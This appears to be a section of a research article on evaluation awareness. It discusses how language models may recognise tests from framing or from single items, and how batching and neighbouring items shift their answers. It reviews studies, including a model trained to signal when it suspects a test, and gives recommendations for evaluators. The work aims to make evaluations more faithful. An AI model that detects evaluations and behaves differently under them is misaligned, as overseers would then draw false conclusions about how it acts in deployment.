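Even a perfect result would only show that recognizing a test affects a model's answers within the experiment. The evaluator wrote both framings, so the "deployment-like" one may differ from real use in ways that matter. A model could also suspect a test in all four conditions, and its answers would then match across conditions but differ from those it gives in deployment.

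Real use can also look like a test, which is probably why the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained used its sign on some of the WildChat prompts. If users often paste in exam questions, a model that reacts to exam questions will also react to them in deployment, and a test that left them out would give the wrong forecast of its behavior there.

The comparison should therefore include items from actual use, such as recent conversations replayed with the new model. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These records contain real tasks in a real environment, which helps to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the setting. The case study notes that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes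 tasks that models probably don't yet perform.

An evaluator might also ask a judge model how realistic each condition looks, but this measure has its own position effect. Menon's *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* reports that judges rate a transcript as more realistic when it comes second in a pair. Comparing transcripts in pairs also made them look more realistic than scoring them one at a time, by 4–7 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge and 28–45 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge should see each pair in both orders, and the evaluator should also report the scores from judging each transcript alone.

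### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to have run this full design. Several have run parts of it:

| Study | Isolated and batched items | Framing | Recognition | Deployment comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salecha and colleagues | Yes | Survey named or not | Measured separately | No |
| Ahmed and colleagues | No | Evaluation or realistic use | Not measured directly | No |
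| *Written Once, Read Differently* | No, but earlier answers varied | Survey or assistant | Not measured | No |
| Marks and Vollberg | Yes | Gambling or stock trading | Not measured | No |
| Williams and colleagues | No | Real, replayed or traditional test | Measured | Yes |

The personality experiment comes closest. Researchers could fairly easily add a deployment-like framing, such as a user asking for help describing a fictional character. A deployment comparison would be harder to find, because users rarely ask a chatbot to rate its own personality. Researchers could instead test whether the ratings predict the model's behavior in ordinary conversations, for example whether a model that calls itself considerate is considerate to users.

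Evaluators sometimes use an easier check: discarding the answers in which a model mentions a test and seeing whether the effect remains. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this with 15 models that received hints about a preferred answer, either from the user or through a tool. The models treated the two sources differently in their reasoning. They also remarked on a test more often when the hint came from the user (2.7% on average, against 0.9% through a tool), so these remarks might have explained the difference.

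The gap remained after the researchers removed those transcripts. In the three models where it widened most, it grew from 0.075 to 0.084, from 0.192 to 0.214 and from 0.215 to 0.241. This is useful evidence that stated recognition doesn't explain the whole gap. But in 11 of the 15 models, flagged transcripts never reached 5% in any condition, so removing them could hardly have eliminated a large gap. The filter would also miss any recognition that a model didn't state.

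### Mistakes in both directions

If a model's answers depend on earlier items but it hasn't recognised a test, an evaluator may distrust it for the wrong reason. Suppose a model grading essays gives harsher marks after a run of excellent ones. An evaluator who concludes that the model has recognised a test would probably make the test more realistic, perhaps with real student names and a plausible school. But the model would still compare each essay with its neighbours unless each one was graded in a separate context.

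A lack of sequential dependence doesn't show that the model has failed to recognise the test, because a single exam question can be enough for it to do so. Donnelly and colleagues' model used its sign on 90.8% of individual MMLU questions, even without the system prompt they had added to encourage it. A batch of such questions would add almost no further evidence, so the answers would show no trend and would match those given to the same questions in isolation.

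Under the invented probabilities from the beginning of this section, finding no dependence would lower the chance of recognition from 50% to 25%, because dependence is absent in 10% of cases with recognition and 30% of cases without it. Those numbers would be badly wrong for a test that the model can recognize from the first item. To detect this kind of recognition, the evaluator has to change the framing of a single item instead of adding more items.

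Recognition may also vary from item to item within a batch. On BBH, Donnelly and colleagues could predict the sign almost perfectly from whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" (AUROC 0.973). In a shuffled batch, the recognised problems would be scattered throughout, so the answers might differ between the two kinds of prompt without showing a trend or depending on the previous item.

A model can also recognise a test and behave as usual. It might know that an arithmetic problem comes from an exam and solve it exactly as it would for a user. The test would then be a good guide to the model's behaviour in deployment, at least for arithmetic. If the model's answers still depended on neighbouring answers, the evaluator would need to account for that dependence but would have no reason to suspect that the model was behaving differently because of the test.

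Failing to find a difference between two conditions does not show that a model behaves the same in both. To show that, the evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. For rates near 50% and a limit of 3 percentage points, this requires at least 2,100 independent answers per condition, even if the measured difference is zero.

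Checking whether a model's reasoning mentions a test is not enough either. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that models that have learned how evaluations are designed may score as safer even when their reasoning doesn't mention being evaluated.

### Recommendations for evaluators

For most evaluations, each item should have a fresh context. Temkit gives the same advice, and adds that evaluators who must batch items should mix those that deserve a yes with those that deserve a no. Mixing is better than sorting, but in Temkit's data, an evenly split history still shifted answers by about 10 percentage points from those given in isolation. Mixing also requires the evaluator to know the right answers in advance, which is impossible when the purpose is to find them.

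If a batch is unavoidable, the evaluator should randomise the order, use several different batches and save the order with the results. Without that record, nobody can later check whether an answer depended on the one before it.

Evaluators should also report results for items presented separately and together when a conclusion could depend on the presentation. In Marks and Vollberg's gambling experiment, kimi-k2.5 rated gains more strongly than equal losses when given each amount alone, but rated losses slightly more strongly when given all the amounts together. An evaluator who used only one presentation would have reported a stable preference that the other contradicts.

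Running every item both in a batch and in isolation may be too expensive, but a random sample is often enough. If batching changes 15% of verdicts, testing 200 items both ways will give an estimate of that share to within about 5 points. The evaluator should also collect a second set of isolated answers as a baseline.

The report should include the answers that the evaluator couldn't classify, separately for each presentation, because a difference between isolated and batched answers can come partly from which answers are missing. Temkit couldn't extract a yes or no from 9.7% of isolated answers, compared with 6.3–7.4% of answers after a history. The overall effect was −0.17 standard deviations, but it would shrink to −0.025 under the least favourable assumption about the missing answers.

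An evaluation should keep its batches if real use is batched. Isolated answers are still worth collecting for a sample of items, because they show which verdicts depend on the other items in the batch.
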